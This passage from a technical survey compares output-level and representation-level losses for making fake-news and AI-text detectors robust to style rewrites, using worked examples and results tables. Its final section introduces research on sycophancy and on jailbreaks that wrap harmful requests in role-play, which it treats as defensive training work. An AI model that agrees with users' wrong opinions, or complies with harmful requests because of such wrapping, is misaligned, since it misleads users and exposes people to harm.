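| Contradiction (MultiNLI) | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| Toxic comments (CivilComments) | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

Group DRO trains the whole network to do well on the subgroup where it performs worst. Training only a new head on the old encoder achieves most or all of the same improvement, though on the comments it lowers average accuracy from 92.1% to 87.2%. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that the encoder had already learned the relevant features and that the original head weighted them badly.

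This result shows that the same vectors can serve a head that relies on a misleading cue and one that largely doesn't. A detector whose encoder captures style can therefore fail if its head learns to rely on style. But a defender doesn't have to remove style from the encoder's representations, provided that the head learns from data in which style doesn't predict the label. SheepDog's training set is roughly of that kind, since real and fake articles both appear in sober and sensational versions.

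### Close vectors, different verdicts

A representation-level penalty has the opposite weakness. With head weights (1, 0) again, the vectors (0.05, 0) and (−0.05, 0) are only 0.1 apart, a hundredth of the distance in the earlier example, but their scores have opposite signs, so they fall into different classes. A training run with a mean squared distance of 0.01 between articles and their rewrites might look like a success and still have pairs like this one.

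Worse, the distance has no natural unit. Dividing every vector by ten and multiplying the head's weights by ten leaves every score, and so every prediction, unchanged, but it reduces the squared distance between the two vectors from 0.01 to 0.0001. A network can therefore cut its alignment loss a hundredfold without becoming any less sensitive to style. Weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, discourages this rescaling but doesn't rule it out.

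Measuring the angle between vectors instead of their distance removes the problem of scale, but two vectors with a small angle between them can still get different verdicts. For example, if the head has weights (0, 1), the vectors (5, 0.05) and (5, −0.05) get different verdicts despite a cosine similarity of 0.9998. Only a difference along the direction that the head uses can change the verdict.

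To get a guarantee from a distance, then, one has to know the head as well. A function's Lipschitz constant is the most by which it can magnify a distance. If the head has the constant $L$, then

$$\|g(h(x)) - g(h(x'))\| \le L\,\|h(x) - h(x')\|.$$

For a one-layer head with weight matrix $W$ followed by softmax, $L$ is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\|W\|$, where $\|W\|$ is the most by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The factor of one half comes from Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, who proved that the distance between two softmax outputs is never more than half the distance between the logits behind them. Many earlier papers had assumed a constant of 1, and Nair also showed that nothing smaller than one half would do. With two classes, the probability of "fake" can change by at most

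$$|p - p'| \le \tfrac{1}{4}\,\|w\|\,\|h(x) - h(x')\|.$$

For the vectors that lie 0.1 apart, the bound is 0.025. The actual probabilities are 51.25% and 48.75%, so the bound is almost exact. Shrinking the vectors tenfold and enlarging the weights tenfold leaves it at 0.025, because the two factors cancel. For the vectors that lie 10 apart, the bound is 2.5, which is useless because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. The true difference is zero, because these vectors differ only in a direction that doesn't affect the output, while the bound is calculated for the direction that affects it most.

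A similar bound applies to the verdict, which can't change as long as $\|w\|$ times the distance between the two vectors is smaller than the size of the score. The gossip version of the Millbrook item had logits of −1 and 2, a score of 3, so with $\|w\| = 1$ any rewrite whose vector lies less than 3 from the original's would also count as fake. The newspaper version scored −1, so its vector must lie at least 4 from the gossip version's. For an article with a score of 0.05, the vectors would have to be less than 0.05 apart to guarantee the same verdict, and no realistic alignment loss would ensure that.

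Like the bound from Pinsker's inequality, these apply only to rewrites that the defender has measured.

### Saturation

When the detector is confident, its outputs can also look closer than they are. Suppose it gives an article a 99.9% probability of "fake" and the rewrite 99%. The corresponding scores, in log-odds, are 6.9 and 4.6, so the change of style has lowered the score by 2.3. The gradient of the KL divergence with respect to the rewrite's score is the difference between the two probabilities, 0.99 − 0.999, or about −0.009. If the two scores were still 2.3 apart but centred on zero, the probabilities would be 76% and 24%, and the gradient would be −0.52, nearly sixty times larger in magnitude.

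This happens because softmax flattens out near 0 and 1. Its slope at a probability $p$ is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at 50% but only 0.001 at 99.9%. When both predictions are near the same end of the scale, a large difference in their scores produces hardly any difference in the output, and so hardly any training signal.

This doesn't matter for that pair alone, because both verdicts are confident and correct. But the effects of style can add up. If an attacker combined three changes that each lowered the score by 2.3, and the effects summed, the score would fall from 6.9 to just below zero and the verdict would change. Each change on its own would add very little to the training loss, as the KL divergence of 0.007 for the first one shows.

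Nielsen and colleagues found an extreme version of this effect with two models rather than two texts. They built pairs of models that agree on the most likely class for every input, but no linear transformation can map one model's representations onto the other's. As they lengthened the class weights to make both models more confident, the KL divergence between the outputs fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The similarity score for the representations, which would be 1 for a perfect linear match, never rose above 0.001. A distance based on log-probabilities barely changed, and they proved that when this distance is small enough, the representations must be similar.

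The obvious remedy is to compare logits instead of probabilities. The gradient of the squared difference between the scores 6.9 and 4.6 is 4.6, about 500 times that of the KL divergence. Another option is to divide the logits by a number, called the temperature, before softmax. At a temperature of 10, the two predictions become 67% and 61%, so the gap is visible again. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Mean Squared Error Loss in Knowledge Distillation*, compared KL divergence with squared error on the logits for distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. They showed that the KL divergence amounts to matching logits at high temperatures and matching labels at low ones. Squared error on the logits worked better than either.

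### Logit pairing in image models

Matching logits already has a history as a defence, and not a happy one. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, wanted to protect image classifiers from tiny changes to the pixels that a person would hardly see. The standard defence, adversarial training, generates such images during training and teaches the classifier their correct labels. Kannan and colleagues added a penalty on the squared difference between the logits $f$ of each image $x_i$ and its altered version $\tilde{x}_i$:

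$$J + \lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \| f(x_i) - f(\tilde{x}_i) \|^2$$

Here $J$ is the usual adversarial training loss, $m$ is the number of images and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. They also tried the KL divergence on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. It did consistently worse there, and they suggested saturated gradients as one possible cause.

Logit pairing seemed to work very well on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Against an attacker who knows the model's weights and tries to force a particular wrong answer, a model trained with adversarial training alone classified 3.9% of the images correctly. Adding logit pairing raised this to 27.9%. Kannan and colleagues thought the penalty led the model to better internal representations, and proposed pairing intermediate features as a next step.

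Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, brought the accuracy down to 0.6%. They used the same kind of attack, which repeatedly nudges the pixels in whichever direction most helps the attacker, but allowed up to a thousand steps instead of the at most ten that Kannan and colleagues had used. The attack produced the attacker's chosen wrong answer 98.6% of the time. Logit pairing had made the loss bumpier around each image, so it took more steps to find pixel changes that fooled the classifier, but such changes still existed.

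The comparison isn't entirely fair to the defence. Kannan and colleagues replied that their published figures came from other models, which they had not released. The one that Engstrom and colleagues attacked had also learned its labels from unaltered images only. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, therefore trained a range of models themselves and attacked each with many random starts. These are the accuracies under their strongest attack:

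| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Unaltered images, with logit pairing | 88.9% | 10.7% | 0.8% |
| Half adversarial images | 88.2% | 7.3% | 9.4% |
| Half adversarial images, with logit pairing | 89.9% | 10.5% | 13.5% |

Pairing added two to four points when half the training images were adversarial. When all of them were, it added almost nothing on Tiny ImageNet and lowered the score by two points on MNIST. The second row is the most relevant to news detectors because, like SheepDog, it uses labels for the originals and a consistency penalty for the altered versions. That was enough on handwritten digits, but it was hardly better than no defence on Tiny ImageNet, the hardest of the three collections.

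Kannan and colleagues found that pairing the logits of random images, usually from different classes, also seemed to give robustness. This should have raised suspicion, because such pairs can't teach a model what to disregard. When Mosbach and colleagues tested this variant on MNIST, it scored 62.4% under the default attack and 4.1% under the strongest.

The likely explanation is the scaling problem again, this time in the logits. A model can reduce the squared distance between logits by making all of them smaller. *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (2019) analyses logit pairing as partly a limit on the size of the logits. For the two Millbrook items, with logits of (−1, 2) and (1, 0), the squared distance is 8. Dividing all four logits by ten reduces it to 0.08. The probabilities of "fake" are then 57% and 48%, so the detector still gives the items different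 verdicts, but with less confidence in both. Cross-entropy on the original penalises this shrinkage, but it rises only from 0.05 to 0.55.

Pairing logits can still be useful. In the image tests in *Toward Learning Robust and Invariant Representations with Alignment Regularization and Data Augmentation*, which covered rotations and changes of texture or contrast, penalties on the logits did substantially better than penalties on the softmax outputs or on the layer before the logits. The paper also measures agreement between outputs separately from accuracy. For each rotated digit, it takes the five digits with the most similar outputs and counts how many are rotations of the same original. Plain augmentation and a cosine penalty had nearly the same accuracy on the worst rotation (93.6% and 93.5%), but scored 58% and 29% on this measure, where the minimum is 20%.

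Style attacks don't follow gradients, so a bumpy loss surface wouldn't hinder them, but a weak test can still overstate robustness. Wu and colleagues' attack never queries the detector, which makes it a weaker test than even a ten-step search, so SheepDog's scores against it are upper limits on the detector's robustness.

### Confidence by layer in zero-shot detectors

Most of these measurements are taken only at the end of the network. Singh and colleagues (2026) also examined earlier layers. They asked LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B whether each article in PolitiFact, GossipCop and LUN was real or fake, with the answers labelled A and B. They assigned the letters at random but kept them the same for an article and its rewrites. After every layer, they applied the model's own output weights to the intermediate vector, a technique called the logit lens, to find out which answer the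 model would give if it stopped there.

They compared confidence with accuracy using the expected calibration error. To compute it, they sorted the answers into ten bins by confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaged the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. A model that is always 95% sure and right half the time has an error of 0.45.

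On unaltered articles, the 32-layer models gave no usable answer until about layer 22. Until then, the most likely next token was usually an ordinary word instead of A or B. Accuracy then rose quickly, confidence overshot it, and the last few layers brought confidence back down. Under Wu and colleagues' attacks, this correction failed. On LUN, averaged over the four attack sets, the final layer gave these results:

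| Model | Accuracy, before → after | Calibration error, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.87 → 0.49 | 0.02 → 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 → 0.53 | 0.07 → 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.77 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 0.30 |

Confidence stayed near 0.95 while accuracy fell to chance. A newsroom that sent only low-confidence cases to a human checker would therefore miss most of these errors.

Nearly all the damage to calibration came from the sensational and emotional rewrites. Across the nine combinations of model and dataset, they raised the calibration error by between 0.22 and 0.40, while objective and neutral rewrites changed it by between −0.03 and +0.10. The curves for the sensational and emotional versions separate from those for the originals in the upper layers, where the answer forms. Singh and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5, which wrote all the rewrites, uses the same alarmist style each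 time, making every article sound fake.

Style may still affect the lower layers. The accuracy and calibration figures depend only on the top answer and its probability, so they don't reflect differences between two vectors that change neither. Finding where an article and its rewrite first diverge would require comparing the vectors themselves.

The study also lacks a control task, which Singh and colleagues call the most important experiment still to do. These models may handle lurid rewrites badly on any task because the text is unusual. Having the same models classify the rewrites by topic would settle this. If they still identified a story as being about a hospital but misclassified whether it was true, the weakness would be specific to detecting fake news. If they also got the topic wrong, the weakness would be more general, and a defence aimed at fake-news cues would not address its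 cause.

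## How can a representation be trained to ignore style and keep content?

An output-level penalty can leave a gossip item at (0.2, 5) and its sober rewrite at (0.2, −5), because the head gives no weight to the coordinate in which they differ. Training the representation means bringing the two vectors together, which is easy to overdo. An encoder that gives every text the same vector removes all information about content along with style. Each method therefore has to discourage the encoder from representing style while encouraging it to preserve content.

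The methods also need different data. Some learn from pairs of an article and its rewrite. Others need only a style label for each text, so the lurid and sober articles can cover unrelated subjects.

### Matching a text with its rewrite

The most direct method adds the squared distance between the two vectors to the usual classification loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{CE}\big(g(h(x)), y\big) + \lambda\,\|h(x) - h(x')\|^2$$

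CE is the cross-entropy, $y$ the correct label, $x'$ the rewrite and $\lambda$ the weight of the penalty. Like a consistency loss on the outputs, the distance term doesn't use the label. For the gossip item and its rewrite, the squared distance is 100. With $\lambda = 1$, the penalty's gradient on each vector has size 20 and lies entirely along the second coordinate, where the gradient of the KL divergence was zero. The penalty moves both vectors towards their midpoint, (0.2, 0).

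An encoder can make the distance term zero by mapping every article to the same vector, but that discards the content along with the style. The classification loss prevents this, because the classifier would then make the same prediction for every article, and its cross-entropy on a balanced dataset couldn't fall below $\ln 2$, or 0.69.

But the classification loss preserves very little of the content. With two classes and a one-layer head, it depends on only one direction of the representation, while the distance term acts on all 768 dimensions. The encoder can satisfy both by sending every fake article to one point and every real article to another. The vector for the Millbrook item would then contain no information about the nurses, the hospital or the vaccine. This is harmless if the encoder has learned the right rule. If it has learned a wrong one, training a new head, as Kirichenko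 and colleagues did, can't repair the detector, because the details that the head would need are gone.

One way to prevent collapse is to train the encoder so that its vector for the rewrite matches a frozen copy's vector for the original. The copy doesn't change during training, so its vectors keep their detail. Activation consistency training, the other method that Irpan and colleagues tested, similarly trains a language model to match its activations on an altered prompt to those on the clean prompt.

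For news, a frozen target includes the tone of the original story. The newspaper version of the Millbrook item would therefore move towards (0.2, 5), the vector of a lurid text, while a lurid rewrite of a sober report would move towards a sober vector. To match these targets, the encoder has to predict the original tone from the story's content. If most of the false stories in a collection come from gossip sites, predicting the original tone is nearly the same as predicting the label, but it relies on the link between tone and truth that the defence is meant to break.

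Another remedy is to penalise any coordinate that hardly varies between articles. This prevents a constant output, but a coordinate can avoid the penalty through any variation that survives rewriting, even if it records only whether an article is about health or sport.

Pair matching also depends on which text features go into the vector. *Enhancing text representation with frequency-domain features for robust fake news detection* (Fei, Shang and colleagues, 2026) adds frequency-domain features. According to Wei and colleagues, the method aligns an article with adversarially altered versions of it, so that the detector relies on stable signals from the claim.

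The standard way to get such features is a Fourier transform, which turns a series of numbers into a sum of slow and fast waves. If one coordinate of the token vectors reads 3, 3, 3, 3 across four words, it has only a slow component, while 3, −3, 3, −3 has only a fast one. The transform can therefore separate what persists through a text from what changes from word to word. This separation should help against swapped words and typos. It seems less suited to style attacks, because a lurid tone usually persists through a whole article, just as the topic does.

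### Contrastive learning

Contrastive learning prevents collapse by comparing each pair with other texts. Its most common loss is InfoNCE, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018) introduced in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. Training takes a batch of $N$ articles, with vectors $u_i$ for the originals and $v_i$ for their rewrites, and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCE}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(u_i, v_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(u_i, v_j)/\tau)}.$$

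The similarity, sim, is usually the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and $\tau$ is the temperature. The fraction is a softmax over the candidates, so the loss is the cross-entropy for the task of identifying an article's rewrite among the $N$ rewrites in the batch.

Suppose the Millbrook gossip item has three candidates. Its own newspaper version has a similarity of 0.7, a gossip item about an actor's divorce has 0.6, and a sober report on interest rates has 0.2. At a temperature of 0.1, the softmax gives them probabilities of 73%, 27% and 0.5%, and the loss is 0.32. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 40%, 36% and 24%, and the loss is 0.92.

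The gradient that pushes a negative away is proportional to its probability. At the lower temperature, the push on the divorce story is 55 times as strong as the push on the interest-rate report, while at the higher temperature it is only 1.5 times as strong. A low temperature therefore concentrates training on the negatives most similar to the article, which is useful if their similarity comes from tone. The divorce story shares the Millbrook item's tone and the correct answer doesn't, so an encoder that relies on tone will pick the wrong candidate.

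A constant encoder can't do well at this task because it makes all candidates equally likely, which gives a loss of $\ln N$, or 3.47 for a batch of 32. InfoNCE therefore doesn't need a second loss to prevent collapse. It also doesn't need labels.

The contrastive loss trains the encoder to keep information that distinguishes an article from the others in its batch. $\ln N - \mathcal{L}_{\text{NCE}}$ is a lower bound on the information that the two sets of vectors share. This bound can't exceed five bits with a batch of 32 articles, or ten bits with 1,024. An article's topic is often enough to identify its rewrite. For example, an encoder that kept only "nurses, hospital, flu vaccine" would match the two Millbrook items correctly, even though it had lost whether the hospital stopped giving the vaccine. Adding negatives that differ from the article in a single fact would train the encoder to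 keep that detail, but could cause new errors when the changed fact doesn't change the label.

If the articles have labels, the defender can treat every text with the same label as a positive. Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020) developed this for images in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*. For a text $i$ with vector $z_i$, and with $P(i)$ as the set of other texts in the batch that share its label, the loss is

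$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_p)/\tau)}{\sum_{a \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_a)/\tau)}.$$

InfoNCE pushes the representations of the divorce story and the Millbrook item apart because they are different articles, but the supervised loss pulls them together if both stories are false.

Supervised contrastive learning works without rewrites, but then it doesn't specifically target style. If most fake articles in the training set are lurid, the encoder can group them by tone. Adding sober and lurid rewrites of every article removes that shortcut, as it does in SheepDog. The contrastive loss is lowest when each class collapses to a single point, so it preserves differences between classes but not between articles in the same class. Pair matching and cross-entropy also allow this collapse, but the contrastive loss pushes the encoder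 towards it.

### Contrastive losses in a detector for news videos

*Exposing Cross-Modal Consistency for Fake News Detection in Short-Form Videos* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies InfoNCE to rewrites in MAGIC³, a detector that classifies short news videos from their titles, descriptions, images and sound. DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrites each text in neutral, formal and sensational styles, and is instructed not to alter the facts.

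MAGIC³ blends the vectors of the original text and the three rewrites, with at least half the weight on the original. Unlike SheepDog, it therefore needs rewrites of every new video's text too. The reported speed of about 680 videos per second excludes the time taken to generate the rewrites.

The contrastive losses pull together the text versions of one video and push away those of other videos. They do the same for the video's text, images and sound, and for its blended text vector and final overall vector. The encoders for text, images and sound stay frozen, so these losses can change only the layers on top of them. The style term is also computed on projections of the text vectors, which an extra layer produces. If that layer filters out tone, the style term can be low even though the text vectors still contain it.

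Many fake videos combine real footage with an invented caption, and MAGIC³ uses the mismatch as one of its clues. Treating the text and images of every video, real or fake, as a positive pair pulls their representations together, which could weaken that clue. The damage is probably limited because a separate part of the detector scores the agreement between text and images from the frozen encoders' output, which the contrastive losses can't change.

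Tian and colleagues tested MAGIC³ on FakeSV, a collection of 3,624 videos in Chinese, and FakeTT, which has 1,991 in English. They trained on the older videos and tested on the most recent 15%. The table gives accuracy, with the AUC in brackets, both in percent:

| Version | FakeSV | FakeTT |
|---|---|---|
| Full MAGIC³ | 86.71 (92.23) | 84.95 (89.08) |
| Without the contrastive losses | 85.75 (92.15) | 82.93 (88.50) |
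| Without the KL penalty under noise | 86.56 (92.23) | 78.37 (88.37) |
| Without the rewrites | 84.49 (91.43) | 80.91 (88.30) |

Removing the contrastive losses lowers accuracy by 0.96 points on FakeSV and 2.02 on FakeTT. With roughly 544 and 299 test videos, that is five or six more errors on each dataset, which could easily be chance. Removing the rewrites adds about a dozen errors on each. As with SheepDog, the rewrites seem to matter more than the loss applied to them.

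The KL penalty, an output-level loss, seems to matter far more on FakeTT than the contrastive losses do. Removing it lowers accuracy by 6.58 points on FakeTT and by 0.15 points on FakeSV. But AUC on FakeTT falls by only 0.71 points, so the detector still ranks the videos almost as well as before. Most of the lost accuracy probably comes from a shift in the detector's scores relative to the cut-off between real and fake.

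This comes close to comparing output-level and representation-level losses on one backbone, but the two losses use different pairs. The contrastive losses compare a text with its rewrites, while the KL penalty compares predictions before and after random noise is added to the internal vectors. Another KL term in MAGIC³ aligns the prediction from the original text with the prediction from the blend of original and rewrites. That term would make a better comparison, but the ablation doesn't isolate it. The accuracy figures are also for ordinary test videos, so they don't measure resistance to a style attack.

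Tian and colleagues measured how much the agreement score for text and images, which runs from 0 to 1, changes when the text is restyled. For real videos, the score's variance across the original and the three rewrites was 0.034 on FakeSV and 0.019 on FakeTT. For fake videos, it was about 0.08 on both, a standard deviation of about 0.28. Parts of MAGIC³ therefore remain very sensitive to style, especially for fake videos. Tian and colleagues attribute the difference to real news staying consistent with its images regardless of wording. DeepSeek may also have changed the content of the fake captions more.

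### Training against a style predictor

Adversarial removal doesn't need pairs. It trains the encoder against a second classifier, $d$, that predicts the style $s$ of a text from its representation:

$$\min_{h,\,g}\;\max_{d}\;\Big[\mathrm{CE}\big(g(h(x)), y\big) - \lambda\,\mathrm{CE}\big(d(h(x)), s\big)\Big]$$

*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2016) made this easy to train by putting a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the added classifier. The layer leaves the vector unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$ in the backward pass. Ordinary gradient descent then improves the added classifier and, in the same step, changes the encoder to make that classifier worse.

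Suppose the predictor gives the Millbrook gossip item an 88% probability of being lurid, which corresponds to a score of 2. The gradient of its loss with respect to that score is 0.88 − 1 = −0.12, so ordinary training would raise the score. With the gradient reversed, the encoder's update lowers it instead. The predictor then learns to use other traces of tone, and the encoder learns to remove those as well. If training succeeds, the predictor ends up giving every text a probability of 50%, with a cross-entropy of 0.69. That result shows only that this predictor has failed, and the representation may still contain traces of style.

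The style labels are easy to obtain. They can be the tones named in the rewriting prompts or the publishers of the articles. With publishers as labels, a defender can use old articles without asking an LLM for rewrites.

Only the classification loss trains the encoder to keep content, and it can conflict with the adversarial term, which trains the encoder to hide style. Suppose that 90% of the lurid articles in a balanced training set are fake and 90% of the sober ones are real. If a classifier labelled every article correctly, its labels would predict tone with 90% accuracy, so it can't do this using a representation that hides tone completely. Rewriting every article in both tones removes the conflict, but the method then needs rewrites, which it otherwise doesn't.

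### Erasing one direction

A much simpler method leaves the encoder as it is and deletes one direction from its output. The defender computes the average vector of the lurid texts and that of the sober ones, takes the difference, and scales it to a length of one. If $v$ is the result, the new representation is

$$h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v.$$

For the gossip item and its rewrite, $v$ is (0, 1). Both vectors become (0.2, 0), and the score stays at 0.2. This method requires texts with style labels but no further training of the encoder.

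Erasing a style direction preserves content only if that direction is at right angles to every direction the head uses. For example, if the vector is (2, 1), the head weights are (1, 0) and the style direction is (0.6, 0.8), the projection onto the style direction is 2, and erasure leaves (0.8, −0.6). The score falls from 2 to 0.8, and the probability of "fake" falls from 88% to 69%. Training a new head can recover some of this loss if the same information is also present along other directions.

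Unlike the adversarial method, linear erasure has a proven guarantee. After the projection, lurid and sober texts have the same average vector. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that no linear predictor of style can then do better than one that ignores the vector, and derived the erasure that achieves this with the smallest average change to the vectors.

The proof covers only linear predictors on the data used to compute the direction. If all sober texts have 0 in some coordinate, while half the lurid ones have 5 and half have −5, the averages are equal and a linear predictor fails. A small neural network could still identify the lurid texts by their distance from zero. A one-layer head can't use this pattern, but the later layers of a language model can.

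### Separate vectors for content and style

Disentanglement uses an encoder that produces two vectors, one for content and one for style, and passes only the content vector to the classification head. Many such methods also train a decoder to reconstruct the text from both vectors. Reconstruction requires the content, so the encoder can't simply discard it, but it can still put some of it in the style vector. Without a decoder, the content vector keeps only what its own prediction task requires.

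Vu and colleagues introduced a method of this kind for fake news, the Content-Style Invariant Detector, in *Enhancing Fake News Detection Resilience Against Style Attacks* (2026). As Wei and colleagues describe it, the method separates an article's factual or deceptive meaning from its writing style, sentiment, credibility cues and presentation. Credibility cues are the hardest of these to separate, because a named source is also part of the content.

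Pu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Generator Barrier*, use disentanglement for another task, deciding whether a human or a machine wrote a text. Their detector has to work on texts from language models that it did not encounter in training, so the style it should ignore is whatever distinguishes one model from another. Because the label itself depends on how a text is written, the content to keep is what machine-written texts have in common.

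BERT turns the text into a vector, and two small networks use it to compute a detection vector $a$ and a generator vector $g$. One classifier predicts "human" or "machine" from $a$, and another predicts from $g$ which family of language models generated the text. Training adds three mechanisms to keep the two vectors separate.

The first is an information bottleneck, which penalises a representation for the amount of information it carries about the input. Each coordinate of the vectors becomes a normal distribution with a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and training samples from it five times per text. The penalty is the KL divergence from a reference distribution. If the reference has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the penalty per coordinate is

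$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\right).$$

A coordinate with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1 adds a penalty of 12.5, and one that matches the reference adds none. In principle, the encoder keeps a feature only if it improves the prediction by more than the penalty it adds. The bottleneck doesn't distinguish style from content, so it removes generator traces only if they don't help the detector on the training data.

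*InfoBERT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) had already used a bottleneck against word-level attacks. It also added a training term that strengthens the link between the vector of the whole text and the vectors of useful, stable words. This term protects content more directly than the bottleneck does.

In Pu and colleagues' detector, the weight of the penalty is only 0.000005. A representation with an unweighted penalty of 1,000 would add 0.005 to the loss, a tenth of the cross-entropy of a text classified with 95% confidence. Training can also adjust the reference distributions, which further weakens the penalty's effect. The random sampling may therefore affect the representation more than the penalty does.

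The next mechanism mixes the vectors of different texts. It rescales one text's detection vector to the mean and spread of another text's generator vector, then blends the result with the original detection vector, which keeps at least half the weight. The classifier must still give the correct label. This resembles training on rewrites, but it changes the style inside the network, without generating any text.

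Gradient reversal comes last. Pu and colleagues freeze both classifiers, $D_a$ for human or machine and $D_g$ for the generator family, and adjust the two small networks with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adapt}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log D_a(y \mid a) + \log D_g(s \mid g) + \log D_a(y \mid R(g)) + \log D_g(s \mid R(a))\big],$$

where $R$ is the gradient reversal layer. Each vector should support its own prediction and spoil the other one. This differs from the original adversarial method, in which the predictor keeps learning. A frozen classifier can't adapt when the networks hide generator traces in a new form. It also rewards confident mistakes. If the networks made every GPT text look like a LLaMA text and the reverse, $D_g$ would always be wrong about them, but the vector would still reveal the generator perfectly to anyone who swapped the labels.

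### Results on unseen generators

Pu and colleagues tested the detector on 20 language models from seven families in the MAGE benchmark, with equal numbers of human and machine texts for each family. They trained on six families and tested on the seventh. The table compares the accuracy of their detector with that of plain BERT and of PECOLA, an earlier detector that uses contrastive learning:

| Family left out of training | BERT | PECOLA | Pu and colleagues |
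|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5 | 60.9% | 65.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT | 78.6% | 81.1% | 82.7% |
| LLaMA | 83.1% | 84.6% | 88.0% |
| OPT | 82.1% | 83.5% | 89.1% |
| GLM | 92.4% | 78.3% | 94.1% |
| BigScience | 96.4% | 87.6% | 96.7% |
| EleutherAI | 96.7% | 83.9% | 97.2% |

The new detector is the most accurate on every family. It beats BERT by 3.8 points on average, with the largest gains where BERT does badly. The 24.2-point gain in the paper's abstract is the gain on GLM over Fast-DetectGPT, a detector without task-specific training. The gain over BERT on GLM is 1.7 points.

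PECOLA scores 1 to 4 points higher than BERT on the four hardest families and 9 to 14 points lower on the other three. Contrastive training may have made it lose cues that transfer well between generators, but PECOLA also differs from BERT in other ways, so the table can't show the cause.

An ablation adds the parts of the new detector one at a time:

| Version | FLAN-T5 | OPT |
|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 60.9% | 82.1% |
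| + two vectors | 62.0% | 83.7% |
| + bottleneck | 65.2% | 87.1% |
| + mixing | 66.8% | 88.3% |
| + gradient reversal | 68.9% | 89.1% |

Splitting the representation alone helps little. The bottleneck brings the largest gain, more than three points on both families, while gradient reversal adds 2.1 points on FLAN-T5 and 0.8 on OPT. Because each row builds on the one above, gradient reversal is applied to a detector that is already better than BERT, and it might add more if it came first.

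Pu and colleagues don't use rewrites or compare their detector with a BERT model trained for consistent outputs. Their results show that their training method improves on plain BERT, but they don't show that working on the representation is better than working on the output.

The method also needs varied training data. With 12,000 training texts from only two families, it reached 73.1% on OPT, about the same as BERT's 72.8%. With the same number of texts from five families, it reached 83.2% and BERT 78.1%. With only two families, a detector can hardly learn which features vary between generators. If the same holds for tone, disentanglement should help less when the training data contains one sober and one lurid voice than when it contains many voices.

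The detector still outperforms BERT on text from newer language models, but its accuracy is low. Accuracy rose from 52.8 to 61.8% on GPT-4, from 61.0 to 68.7% on GPT-5, from 63.3 to 71.0% on DeepSeek-R1 and from 51.6 to 57.1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The result on Claude means that the detector relies on few features that Claude's texts share with those of the models it trained on.

### Results under attack

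With OPT as the unseen family, Pu and colleagues also deleted, inserted, swapped or replaced words in the test texts. Their detector's average accuracy fell from 89.1% to 72.1%, and BERT's fell from 82.1% to 67.3%. They report that their detector loses less than BERT, which is true of the F1 score (14.3 points against 17.4) but not of accuracy (17.0 points against 14.8). The detector already had most of its advantage on clean text, before any attack.

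The detector's advantage over BERT also depended on the type of edit. It was 11 points more accurate when words were missing, but the two were about equal when words were swapped, at 66.5 and 66.9%. Swapping words changes only their order, so the detection vector apparently still depends heavily on word order.

Pu and colleagues then used three attacks that query the detector and search for edits that fool it. PWWS and TextFooler replace words with synonyms, and DeepWordBug introduces misspellings. SCRN is another earlier detector, built to remain stable when its input is noisy. The figures are the shares of attacks that succeeded:

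| Attack | BERT | SCRN | Pu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 30.7% | 27.4% | 27.2% |
| TextFooler | 61.5% | 58.7% | 54.5% |
| DeepWordBug | 46.1% | 30.9% | 22.4% |

The new detector halves the success rate of misspelling attacks but lowers that of synonym attacks by only three to seven points. TextFooler, a synonym attack, still succeeds more than half the time. Synonym attacks resemble style attacks more closely than misspelling attacks do.

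## Which works better when the two are compared directly?

A fair comparison would use one model and one set of text pairs, and change only where the penalty acts. Pu and colleagues did not test an output-level alternative, and Tian and colleagues used different pairs for their two kinds of loss. Irpan and colleagues came much closer to a fair comparison, but they used language models instead of classifiers.

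They studied sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's opinion even when it is wrong, and jailbreaks, where a model complies with a harmful request it would refuse if put plainly, because misleading text such as a role-play surrounds it. In both cases the extra text is a cue that should not affect the model's response, just as tone should not affect a fake-news detector's output.

The model still makes a binary decision, such as whether to agree or whether to comply. But it expresses that decision in a reply of many tokens, each chosen from a large vocabulary, whereas a news detector returns a single probability. The pairs also differ, because a jailbreak adds text around a request and usually leaves the request's words unchanged, while a style attack can replace nearly every word.

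### The two losses

Each training example pairs a clean prompt $x$ with a wrapped prompt $x'$, which adds the cue. For sycophancy, the clean prompt is a multiple-choice question, and in the wrapped prompt the user also says they prefer a particular wrong option.

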